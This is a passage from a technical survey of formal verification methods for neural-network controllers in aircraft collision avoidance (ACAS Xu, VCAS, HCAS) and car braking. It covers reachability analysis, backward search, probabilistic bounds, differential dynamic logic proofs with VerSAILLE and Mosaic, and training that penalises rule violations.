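Smaller cells reduce both errors but take more computation. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) analysed networks for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small uncrewed aircraft. The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million they proved that the same networks never led to an NMAC under the same model of motion.

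### What the 2019 proofs cover

Julian and Kochenderfer first analysed the VCAS networks for intruders in level flight. They used 653,600 cells, making them smaller where the aircraft were close in height, and the solver took 5.54 hours of processor time to answer 52.5 million queries.

Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume more predictable pilots than the model used to build the table did. That model can give extreme accelerations a low probability, whereas reachability analysis includes every possible acceleration, however unlikely. Under "clear of conflict", for example, the table's model lets the ownship accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, but they began the proof with a limit of 3 ft/s². They also began with exact accelerations of 12.2 ft/s² for ordinary advisories and 13.4 ft/s² for strengthened ones. They then widened every limit by δ until an NMAC appeared in the reachable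 set.

| δ (ft/s²) | Minimum vertical separation when the countdown reaches zero | Minimum once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | No |

At δ = 5, a pilot told to climb may accelerate upwards at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², so the proof covers quite a sluggish response. The result at δ = 6 could be a false alarm. With the three-second pilot delay, NMACs were reachable even at δ = 0, because the network kept reversing its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer removed these NMACs by making the system keep its previous advisory instead of reversing a second time.

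HCAS was harder to verify. The equations for range and bearing gave loose bounds, so the networks were trained to take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side instead. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. At δ = 0, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship also flies straight unless advised to turn, in which case it turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second. Under these conditions, the networks always kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally once vertical separation was lost.

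Even slightly widening the range of turn rates put an NMAC in the reachable set. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. These networks alerted more often, and the proof succeeded with δ at 0.2 degrees per second. That is still narrow, since the table's model lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction.

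The HCAS proof also failed in initial studies when both aircraft flew at the same speed. It failed again when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the range. With that error, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns, and the solver took about a hundred times as long. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or preventing repeated ones, as they did for VCAS.

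The method also checks the aircraft only once a second. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this is not fully sound, because a collision could happen between checks. Their method bounds the motion at every instant. For HCAS at δ = 0, the proof has 546 feet to spare, which is enough to rule out a collision between checks. No moment is more than half a second from a check, and in that time the aircraft, flying at 200 and 185 feet per second, can get at most 193 feet closer. VCAS at δ = 5 has only one foot to spare, so the objection still applies to it.

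### Searching backwards from a collision

A *backward* search starts with the collision states and works back to the earlier states that could have led to them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that forward sets are mainly useful for checking a system from a particular set of starting states. Backward sets show more generally which states safety is guaranteed from.

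Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied a backward search to the 45 early ACAS Xu networks that are now a standard benchmark for open-loop solvers. They rounded each state before passing it to the network, which left few enough possible inputs to run the network on all of them.

The search divides the NMAC states into small pieces. For each piece and each possible last advisory, it reverses one second of motion to find the states the aircraft could have come from. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the states in which a network would have issued that advisory. It repeats these steps until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, the rounded system has a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

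Because the search is exact for the rounded system, it avoids the false alarms of the forward method. The original system may still behave differently, so Bak and Tran replay each path without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they use finer rounding and search again.

They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They covered the full speed ranges used to train the networks, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

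In one case, a slow ownship began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into that path. Comparing collision rates with and without the system can hide such cases, because the system may prevent many more collisions than it causes.

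A third collision developed over 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. Christensen and colleagues later identified the same jump in the inputs as a reason HCAS networks are hard to fit.

Bak and Tran also ran ordinary simulations from starting states drawn evenly from the full ranges. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch of 1.5 million runs produced about 17 NMACs on average. When one was climbing or descending relative to the other, the average was 0.07. In 150 million runs at the same height, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

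### One proof of safety, one set of collisions

Irfan and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Bak and Tran. They first tested *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the advisory the network chooses. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes, leaving out the gaps between groups, where the advisory should change. For each of 45 networks, they then tested about 1% of the boxes to see whether the network gave the expected advisory throughout each box.

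The median network gave the expected advisory in 99.66% of the tested volume, and the worst did so in 67.03%. Every network gave a different advisory for some inputs. The closed-loop analysis nevertheless proved that the networks kept the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart when vertical separation was lost. The system can therefore be safe despite small areas of unexpected advice, if the aircraft never enter them or later advisories compensate for them.

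| | Irfan and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ACAS sXu prototype, five layers of 30 units | Early ACAS Xu, six layers of 50 units |
| Ownship speed | Fixed at 186 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | Fixed at 142 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight |
| Pilot response | Immediate and exact | Immediate and exact |
| Method | Forward, with over-approximation | Backward, with rounded states |
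| Result | No NMAC reachable | NMACs found and confirmed without rounding |

The most important difference is speed. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the HCAS values and tested their networks again, they proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds. They also proved it safe for every intruder speed when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second they found a collision in the original system. The same networks can therefore pass or fail depending on which speeds the analysis includes.

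The two studies are consistent, but Irfan and colleagues' proof covers much less of the system's intended use. Their table has six ownship speeds and twelve intruder speeds, and the proof covers only one of the 72 combinations. It doesn't cover a slow ownship facing a fast intruder, the situation that produced many of the collisions Bak and Tran found. Bak and Tran's proofs apply only to a system that rounds its inputs, as Christensen and colleagues' system does.

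Irfan and colleagues applied the same forward analysis to the original sXu table and could guarantee only 781 feet of separation. When they allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, they could guarantee 819 feet with the networks but only 410 with the table, less than the required 500. At 0.2 degrees per second, they could prove neither safe. These results show that replacing the table with networks did not make safety harder to prove, but because the distances are guaranteed minimums, they don't show that the table would perform worse in flight.

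### Checking only the critical states

A method can use the laws of motion without following whole encounters by first finding the states where the next action matters. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simplified two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to hit the other, the ownship, whose maximum vertical acceleration is a third greater.

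They called a state *critical* if the ownship could still avoid a collision whatever the intruder did, but only by taking a suitable action immediately. In some other states, the ownship can still escape at the next step after any action, so the network cannot make a fatal mistake there. In the rest, no action can guarantee an escape. The network therefore only needs to choose a safe acceleration in every critical state, and a solver can check these decisions one at a time.

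The state space had 23.2 million cells, of which about 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cells. Genin and colleagues found actual collision scenarios in over 90% of the rest, so most failed proofs were due to real faults.

Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios visited a critical cell, so most random tests would have covered encounters in which the network's choices could not cause a collision. The low share also means that some of the faults may lie in states this network rarely or never reaches. Establishing whether they do would take a forward analysis.

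The result is weak evidence about networks trained on rule-based labels. This network had only two layers of 16 units and was trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes. Its training included no labels showing which accelerations were safe in the critical states.

### Bounding the probability of an NMAC

Ordinary reachability treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of pilot errors the same as a routine response, because both are possible. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC, using a model that assigns a probability to each possible movement.

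The method again divides the states into cells and finds the advisories possible in each. It gives every NMAC cell a probability of 1 and then repeatedly updates the others:

$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A(c)}\ \sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C_i(c,a)}P(c')$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of movement *i*, such as the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction, and *Cᵢ*(*c*, *a*) is the set of cells that movement *i* could lead to. The formula uses the worst advisory possible in the cell and the worst cell each movement could lead to.

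Suppose the network could advise either a climb or a descent in some cell, and that the pilot complies 80% of the time and does the opposite 20% of the time. If the network advises a climb and the pilot climbs, the aircraft end up in a cell with a limit of 0.01 or 0.03. If the pilot descends instead, they end up in a cell with a limit of 0.10. Using the larger limit for compliance, the limit for the climb advisory is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044. If the limit for the descent advisory is 0.026, the cell as a whole gets the larger of the two, 0.044.

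Katz and colleagues applied the method to VCAS networks. In their model, the pilot responds after a one-second delay. After any advisory except "clear of conflict", the ownship accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate up, accelerate down or hold its vertical rate.

The first test of the method used an intruder descending at 90 feet per second. With 340,000 cells, the limit was 1, which gives no information. Splitting cells wherever the possible next cells had very different limits raised the count to 8.9 million and lowered the limit to 0.0305. The networks did not change, so the whole reduction came from removing over-approximation.

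For all encounters that start 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0605. This upper bound falls to 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight with no active alert. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expect that more computation would lower both bounds.

A limit of 6% is too high to support certification by itself. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 6% is per encounter, applies to the worst starting state, and assumes a pilot who often moves the wrong way. The analysis was still useful, because it exposed an error in how the team had set bounds when generating the networks' policy.

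### Recent results and the time limit

Closed-loop tools have their own annual competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems. In the adaptive cruise control problem, the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, although one modelled a controller that acts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

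Another problem uses VCAS networks. The ownship is 129 to 133 feet above a level intruder and descending towards it, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed this problem for pilots who always choose the middle of the permitted accelerations and for pilots who always choose the worst.

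| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

The two tools needed less than half a second for each case. A third tool, JuliaReach, got the same results for the middle acceleration, the only one it was tested on.

No controller could have prevented the violations at the two highest rates. The strongest upward acceleration the problem allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if it accelerates upwards at that rate from the start. This would not be an NMAC, because the aircraft would still be 23 seconds away from losing horizontal separation.

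The competition also includes a simple model of an aeroplane with 12 state variables, whose controller must limit sideways drift and changes in attitude. Three tools found violations. Across all 12 problems, the set of proved, violated and unresolved cases was essentially the same as in 2025. The networks had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, so they were much smaller than some of the networks that open-loop solvers can handle.

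Closed-loop analysis is harder to scale because the error from each step feeds into the next. Many tools also bound the network and the motion separately, which discards information about how the two are related. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine all time steps into one large calculation and apply branch and bound to the network and the motion together. They report significant improvements over earlier solvers but still call scalability the central obstacle.

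Their definition of safety covers a fixed number of time steps, as do the competition's problems. That can be enough if the encounter ends within those steps. Clavière and colleagues, for instance, stop when the intruder leaves the ownship's sensor range, which they expect to happen within 20 seconds. The competition's VCAS proofs cover only ten seconds and stop with 15 seconds left on the countdown, before an NMAC can occur.

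Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs needed no time limit because their reachable sets eventually stopped changing, which for HCAS took 115 seconds after the countdown reached zero. Bak and Tran needed no limit because their backward searches ran out of earlier states. Neither outcome is certain for other systems, and both proofs depended on having few state variables. Proving the rule itself safe for all time, and then checking that the network obeys it, removes the need to follow encounters step by step.

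## The view that the rule should be proved first and the network proved to obey it

If a rule provably prevents collisions for all time, a network that never breaks the rule prevents them too. Supporters of this view therefore verify safety in two steps. First, a person uses a theorem prover to prove, independently of the network, that a vehicle following the rule never collides. A solver then checks that the network makes only decisions that the rule permits. This check doesn't need a model of motion because the proof already covers motion.

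Proving the rule separately saves work. Engineers may retrain a network many times, but the vehicle's laws of motion stay the same, so they repeat only the check on the network. The guarantee also has no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip lasts.

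### A program for the car and its controller

*Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a logic for proving statements about systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. It describes such a system as a *hybrid program*, which looks like an ordinary program but can also contain differential equations. For a vehicle, the program alternates any number of times between a control part that picks an action and a motion part that lets the vehicle move.

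| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* := −*b* | Set *a* to −*b* |
| *P* ; *Q* | Run *P*, then *Q* |
| *P* ∪ *Q* | Run either *P* or *Q* |
| ?*F* | Continue only if *F* is true |
| {*v*′ = *a* & *F*} | Let *v* change at the rate *a* for some time, while *F* stays true |
| *P*\* | Repeat *P* any number of times, including zero |

Take the earlier car, with distance *d*, speed *v*, braking *b*, acceleration *A* and a control period of at most *T* seconds. Write *D*(*v*) for the braking rule's threshold for accelerating:

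$$D(v)=\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2}+Tv\right)$$

The hybrid program is then

$$\Big(\underbrace{\big(a:=-b\ \cup\ (?\,d>D(v);\ a:=A)\big)}_{\text{control}};\ \underbrace{t:=0;\ \{d'=-v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ v\ge 0\wedge t\le T\}}_{\text{motion}}\Big)^{*}$$

In the control part, the car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it passes the test. The motion part starts a clock and lets the car move until the next decision, at most *T* seconds later. The condition *v* ≥ 0 prevents the car from moving backwards when it brakes.

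The program doesn't specify whether the car brakes or accelerates when both are allowed, or exactly how long it waits between decisions. One proof therefore covers every controller whose choices the program allows, including one that decides more often than every *T* seconds. The control part of the program is called the car's control envelope.

Putting a program in square brackets makes a claim about all its possible runs. The safety claim for the car is

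$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b}\ \rightarrow\ [\text{program}]\ d>0$$

In words, if the car starts with enough room to stop, it will never reach the obstacle, however many times the program repeats.

### Proving the braking rule

Nobody can check infinitely many repetitions individually, so the proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that, once true, stays true after every step. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) divides the proof into showing that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that one pass through the program preserves it. For the car, the invariant is *d* > *v*²/(2*b*).

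**It holds at the start.** The claim assumes this. A car that starts too close to stop will crash whatever its controller does.

**It implies safety.** The stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative, so a car with more room than that is a positive distance from the obstacle.

**One pass preserves it.** Let *M* be the car's spare room, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the spare room changes at the rate

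$$M'=-v-\frac{va}{b}=-v\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

Under full braking, *a* = −*b*, so the rate is zero and *M* stays as it was. If the car accelerates, *M* shrinks at the rate *v*(1 + *A*/*b*). In *t* seconds the car covers *vt* + *At*²/2 metres, counting *v* as its speed at the start, so it loses

$$\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(vt+\frac{At^2}{2}\right)$$

metres of spare room. The loss is greatest at *t* = *T*, where it equals the extra term in *D*(*v*). The car accelerates only if *d* > *D*(*v*), which means that it has more spare room than it can lose before the next decision. *M* therefore stays positive, and the proof is complete.

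With the earlier values of *b* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s, a car 60 metres away at 20 m/s has 20 metres more than it needs to stop. Accelerating for one period uses 14.35 of those metres and leaves 5.65. The car is then 49.75 metres away at 21 m/s. Accelerating again would require 59.15 metres, so it has to brake.

The proof works for any positive *b*, *A* and *T*, so engineers with a different car only have to recompute the threshold. The argument for the braking case uses only the rate at which *M* changes. In dL, such arguments can work even when the differential equations for the motion have no closed-form solution.

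The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs like this one. It breaks the claim into smaller claims until only statements about real numbers remain, then passes those to an arithmetic procedure. According to Quesel and colleagues, that procedure always gives an answer, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially.

### From a proved program to a test on one decision

The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope. To check whether a particular controller does, engineers need a condition that applies to a single decision.

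The condition to check must limit the controller's next action, because a controller can satisfy the invariant now and still be about to break it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.8, and can take in up to 1 litre per second, and that its controller acts every half second. If the controller opens the inlet fully now, the total will reach 10.3 litres by its next decision, and the tank will overflow. The condition should therefore limit the inflow to the remaining room divided by the control period, which here is 0.4 litres per second.

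ModelPlex derives such conditions automatically from the hybrid program. It writes *a*⁺ for the value of *a* after the decision and asks whether some run of the control part could have produced that value. It then replaces each piece of the program with arithmetic. A choice between two actions becomes "or", a test becomes a condition that must hold, and an assignment becomes an equation. For the car, this gives

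$$a^+=-b\quad\text{or}\quad\big(a^+=A\ \text{and}\ d>D(v)\big)$$

The full condition also requires the decision to leave *d* and *v* unchanged, because a controller can't move the car instantly. The theorem prover proves that the envelope allows any decision meeting the condition. This proof matters for larger programs, where a person copying out conditions by hand could easily miss one.

Mitsch and Platzer designed ModelPlex to check a running system's decisions against a condition. The same condition can serve as a specification for a network before anyone deploys it.

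### VerSAILLE: a question about the network alone

VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues introduced, combines the invariant with the ModelPlex condition. The network must meet the condition in every state where the invariant holds. A solver therefore looks for a violation, a state in which

$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b},\qquad \text{the network accelerates},\qquad d\le D(v)$$

If the network never chooses an action that the proved rule forbids, every step the car takes under the network is also a step of the proved program, so the safety proof applies to the network too. Teuber and colleagues make this argument exact by describing the network as a hybrid program with identical behavior and proving that the safety proof then applies to it. Their theorem assumes that the solver used to check the network never misses a violation.

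The query specifies where the network must not accelerate at each speed. With the values used above, the ranges are as follows.

| Speed | Distances at which the network must not accelerate |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | More than 10 m, up to 17.35 m |
| 20 m/s | More than 40 m, up to 54.35 m |
| 30 m/s | More than 90 m, up to 111.35 m |

This query addresses the complaint that hand-picked open-loop properties leave gaps. A network could satisfy the property "never accelerate between 40 and 50 metres at 20 m/s" and still accelerate at 52 metres, but it would fail the query. The query does not cover what the network does at 39 metres and 20 m/s, because a car that starts in a safe state and follows the rule never reaches that state.

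Networks usually learn from a limited range of inputs, such as distances up to 100 metres. VerSAILLE lets engineers restrict the check to that range, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a car that leaves it. The guarantee also applies only to the model of the car. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states more generally that dL proofs imply the safety of a real system only as far as the model describes it adequately.

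### Mosaic: straight lines first, exact arithmetic afterwards

Standard network solvers can't answer this query because they accept only *linear* conditions, whose boundaries are straight. The stopping distance contains *v*², so the boundary of this condition is curved. If the network outputs an acceleration instead of choosing between two fixed actions, the condition also contains the square of that output.

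Some simpler systems avoid the problem. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes an imaginary car that sets its velocity *v* directly and must keep its position *p* positive. Most modern solvers could check the resulting linear condition, *p* + *Tv* > 0, but this condition is not enough for a car with momentum.

Mosaic, the second method that Teuber and colleagues introduced, extends a standard solver to conditions made of polynomials. It works in four steps.

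1. **Enclose each curve between straight lines.** For speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, the stopping distance *v*²/10 lies between 5*v* − 62.5 and 5*v* − 60. The lines are 2.5 metres apart, and shorter speed ranges would bring them closer together.
2. **Divide the inputs into regions.** Within each region, the conditions on the inputs are linear. Mosaic collects all the forbidden outputs for that region into one query, so that the solver analyses each region only once.
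3. **Run the standard solver.** Because the straight lines make the forbidden set slightly too large, the solver can miss no real violation but may report some false ones.
4. **Check each reported violation exactly.** Around any input there is a region in which no ReLU unit switches between its two cases, so the network is a simple linear formula there. Mosaic puts that formula into the original curved condition and asks an arithmetic solver whether a violation really exists.

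Suppose a network accelerates when the distance is 81 metres and the speed is 25 m/s. The exact threshold is 80.35 metres, so the decision is safe. Using the upper line for the stopping distance raises the threshold to 82.85 metres, so the standard solver would report a false violation, which the exact check removes.

The last step is computationally manageable because the arithmetic solver needs at most one variable for each network input (two for the car), however many units the network has. Mosaic is a complete method, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

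Grouping the outputs by region also saves a lot of work. Queries for VCAS contained up to 112 distinct conditions, joined by "and" and "or" and nested up to nine levels deep. For one of the networks, writing out every combination the logic allows could give 39 trillion separate cases, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

### Six of eight VCAS networks failed

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V and tested it on Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS networks. They took the rule from regions that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe.

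The check covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and countdowns from 6 to 40 seconds. The results cover the eight networks for previous advisories other than "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Time to first violation | Violating regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
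| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
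| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one violation, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reversed it to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which led to an NMAC six seconds later. Teuber and colleagues describe the NMAC as avoidable.

Most of the time spent checking the unsafe networks went into listing every violating region. An engineer who only wanted to know whether a network was safe could have stopped after finding the first one. The number of regions doesn't measure how much of the input range is unsafe, because each region is a piece of that range on which the network is linear, and these pieces vary in size.

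Without the exact arithmetic step, the "do not climb" network would have failed verification because of false violations from the straight-line approximations.

The two positive results don't cover moments when the network advises "clear of conflict", which Jeannin and colleagues had also left out. They also apply only to level intruders. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found violations in both networks, so none of the eight is safe in general.

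### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues compared their approach with four closed-loop tools, using a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Their network had four layers of 64 units. They ran the tools on a tiny part of the state space and tried 4 to 12 configurations of each.

| Tool | Share of states | Time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 s | Safe for 0.1 s |
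| JuliaReach | 0.009% | – | Unknown |
| CORA | 0.009% | – | Unknown |
| POLAR | 0.009% | – | Unknown |
| N³V | 100% | 124 s | Safe with no time limit |

The N³V result holds for a retrained network and excludes a small set of states at very short distances, where a backup controller would have to brake.

The table makes N³V look better than a like-for-like test would. The closed-loop tools had to compute the effects of motion, while N³V started from a rule that people had already proved. The closed-loop tools also do better on other systems. In the 2026 competition, for example, four of them proved a different cruise-control system safe for five seconds.

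A fairer test would give a closed-loop tool the same invariant and check whether the car can ever leave it. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, which accepts only straight-edged regions, so they had to leave out states close to the curved boundary, where the network was most likely to choose an action that led to a collision. With one setting, NNV reported both the retrained network and its predecessor as safe over a range of distances, although the predecessor had known violations.

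Six general arithmetic solvers, given the whole network as one large formula, ran out of time or memory or returned "unknown". N³V found the original network's violations in 87 seconds.

Another case study shows why supporters of this view don't rely on testing. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and in testing the airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe decisions in large parts of the input range. The training used random gusts, and the dangerous sequences were so rare that the test never produced them.

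### Finding the rule and the invariant

The main drawback of this approach is that somebody has to find a rule and an invariant that work. In the car example, both follow from the stopping distance, but the proof for ACAS X took hundreds of hours of human work.

Software can't remove this work entirely. Quesel and colleagues explain that safety of hybrid systems is not even *semi-decidable*, which means that no program is guaranteed to eventually confirm every true safety claim. People also have to choose a model that is simple enough to prove safe but still realistic. Quesel and colleagues begin with a stop-sign controller that reacts at the exact moment the car must brake, because such controllers are often easier to prove safe than ones that run at intervals, as real computers do.

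Some vehicles move in ways that current tools can't handle. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a drone modelled on the gliding seed of the plant *Alsomitra*. The task needed a guarantee without a time limit, but the drone's motion was too complex for tools such as KeYmaera X. The paper therefore uses two weaker checks, one that leaves out the overall motion of the system and another that covers only a limited time.

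Supporters reply that the effort is worthwhile because people can reuse the result. The ACAS X rule was already available when Teuber and colleagues needed it, and proofs also exist for cars, trains and ground robots. Checking an existing proof is also quick. Prebet and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to a highway car whose braking power and reaction time can vary, and KeYmaera X checked each of their eight main proofs in less than two minutes. Tools can also automate some of the work, as KeYmaera can find simple invariants and CESAR can construct control envelopes.

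Another way to reduce the work is to learn the invariant. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, discusses VerSAILLE alongside barrier functions, which can also guarantee safety without a time limit. A network can learn a barrier function from data, but someone still has to prove the learned function valid. Teuber and colleagues report that related methods had handled networks of no more than about 30 units in similar settings, while the VCAS networks they checked had 270. The reply is therefore convincing for vehicles with well-understood motion, such as cars in a lane, and much weaker for a new kind of aircraft.

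### Violations that do no harm

A network can also break a cautious rule without causing danger. Suppose engineers prove the braking rule for decisions every half second, but the car decides every tenth of a second. A network that accelerates once at 20 m/s and 50 metres and then brakes does no harm, but the solver still reports a violation.

The check also covers every state that satisfies the invariant, even those the network would never steer the vehicle into. This may help explain why Julian and Kochenderfer could prove VCAS networks safe against level intruders while Teuber and colleagues found six of eight unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proof covered only the states its analysis found reachable, and it assumed an upper limit on the pilot's acceleration, whereas the rule sets only a minimum. Jeannin and colleagues' basic rule also ignores later advisories that could correct a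 mistake.

The networks also differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. The 2019 study used networks with five layers of 25 units, while Teuber and colleagues describe theirs as having six layers of 45.

In Prebet and colleagues' highway study, N³V found 14,917 violating regions in one network. Simulations based on sample states from those regions produced 538 crashes when the car in front drove normally and 3,593 when it braked hard. These counts show that many violations lead to a crash only if something unusual happens. We can't tell from them how many violations are harmless, because a state that causes no crash in one simulation may cause one if the other car behaves differently.

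One remedy is a more permissive rule, though it usually takes more work to prove. Prebet and colleagues recommend designing envelopes that allow as much safe behaviour as possible, and Jeannin and colleagues' "safeable" regions do this for aircraft by taking later advisories into account. Supporters can also point out that a safe network may fail verification against a cautious rule, but a dangerous one will not pass as long as the model is right.

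The other remedy is to change the network until it obeys the rule. The original following-car network produced unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs, and some of these actions caused crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues resumed training and started about 13% of the runs inside the violating regions. After two rounds, violations remained only at very short distances.

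## The view that proof should be part of training

Retraining removed most of the violations in Teuber and colleagues' following-car network, but this wasn't guaranteed. Engineers can see from a counterexample where a network fails, but not which of its thousands of weights to change. Kheterpal and Jeannin point out in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training* that retraining may leave the same counterexample in place or create new ones, because training doesn't guarantee the right answer even on the training examples. Supporters of this view therefore use proof tools during training.

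### Penalizing violations over a region

A *region penalty* measures the worst output the network could produce anywhere in a region, whereas an ordinary loss measures errors at individual points. To compute the penalty, a program divides the states into cells, bounds the network's outputs over each cell, and adds to the loss wherever the bound breaks the rule. The bound is a formula in the network's weights, so training can reduce the penalty like any other error.

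The earlier braking network accelerates only when *m* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) − 1.5 is at least zero. Between 40 and 50 metres at 20 m/s, the simplest range calculation gave an upper bound of 0.5 on *m*, so training would add a penalty of 0.5 even though the network never accelerates there. Training could remove the penalty by lowering the constant from −1.5 to just below −2. The network would then start accelerating at about 55 metres instead of 52.5, slightly beyond the rule's threshold of 54.35. Smaller cells can also prevent needless penalties, and here it is enough to split the cell at 45 metres, as in the earlier proof.

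Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, applied a region penalty to a simulated rectangular robot that moves and turns in two rooms joined by a corridor. They first trained networks on 500 collision-free paths from a planning program. They then divided the robot's safe positions and headings into cells and bounded where it could be one step after starting in each cell. The new loss was

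$$J+\lambda\sum_{C}V(C)^2$$

where *J* is the original loss and *V*(*C*) measures how far the possible next states from cell *C* extend outside the cells known to be safe. They retrained for 50 rounds, raising λ from zero and subdividing cells where violations remained possible.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 50 units | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cells after first refinement | 6,990 | 1,180 | 5,536 |
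| Final λ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Reduction in volume of possible next states outside the safe cells | 84.6% | 54.4% | 30.9% |
| Reduction in cells with possible violations | 31.6% | 15.3% | 9.5% |
| Original loss *J*, before and after | 3.420, 3.666 | 3.420, 3.611 | 3.535, 3.795 |

Possible violations fell in all three networks, while the original loss rose by 6 to 7%. The table doesn't show whether smaller cells, more layers or a larger λ helped most, because at least two of them differ in each comparison. Some of the improvement may also come from tighter bounds rather than safer motion.

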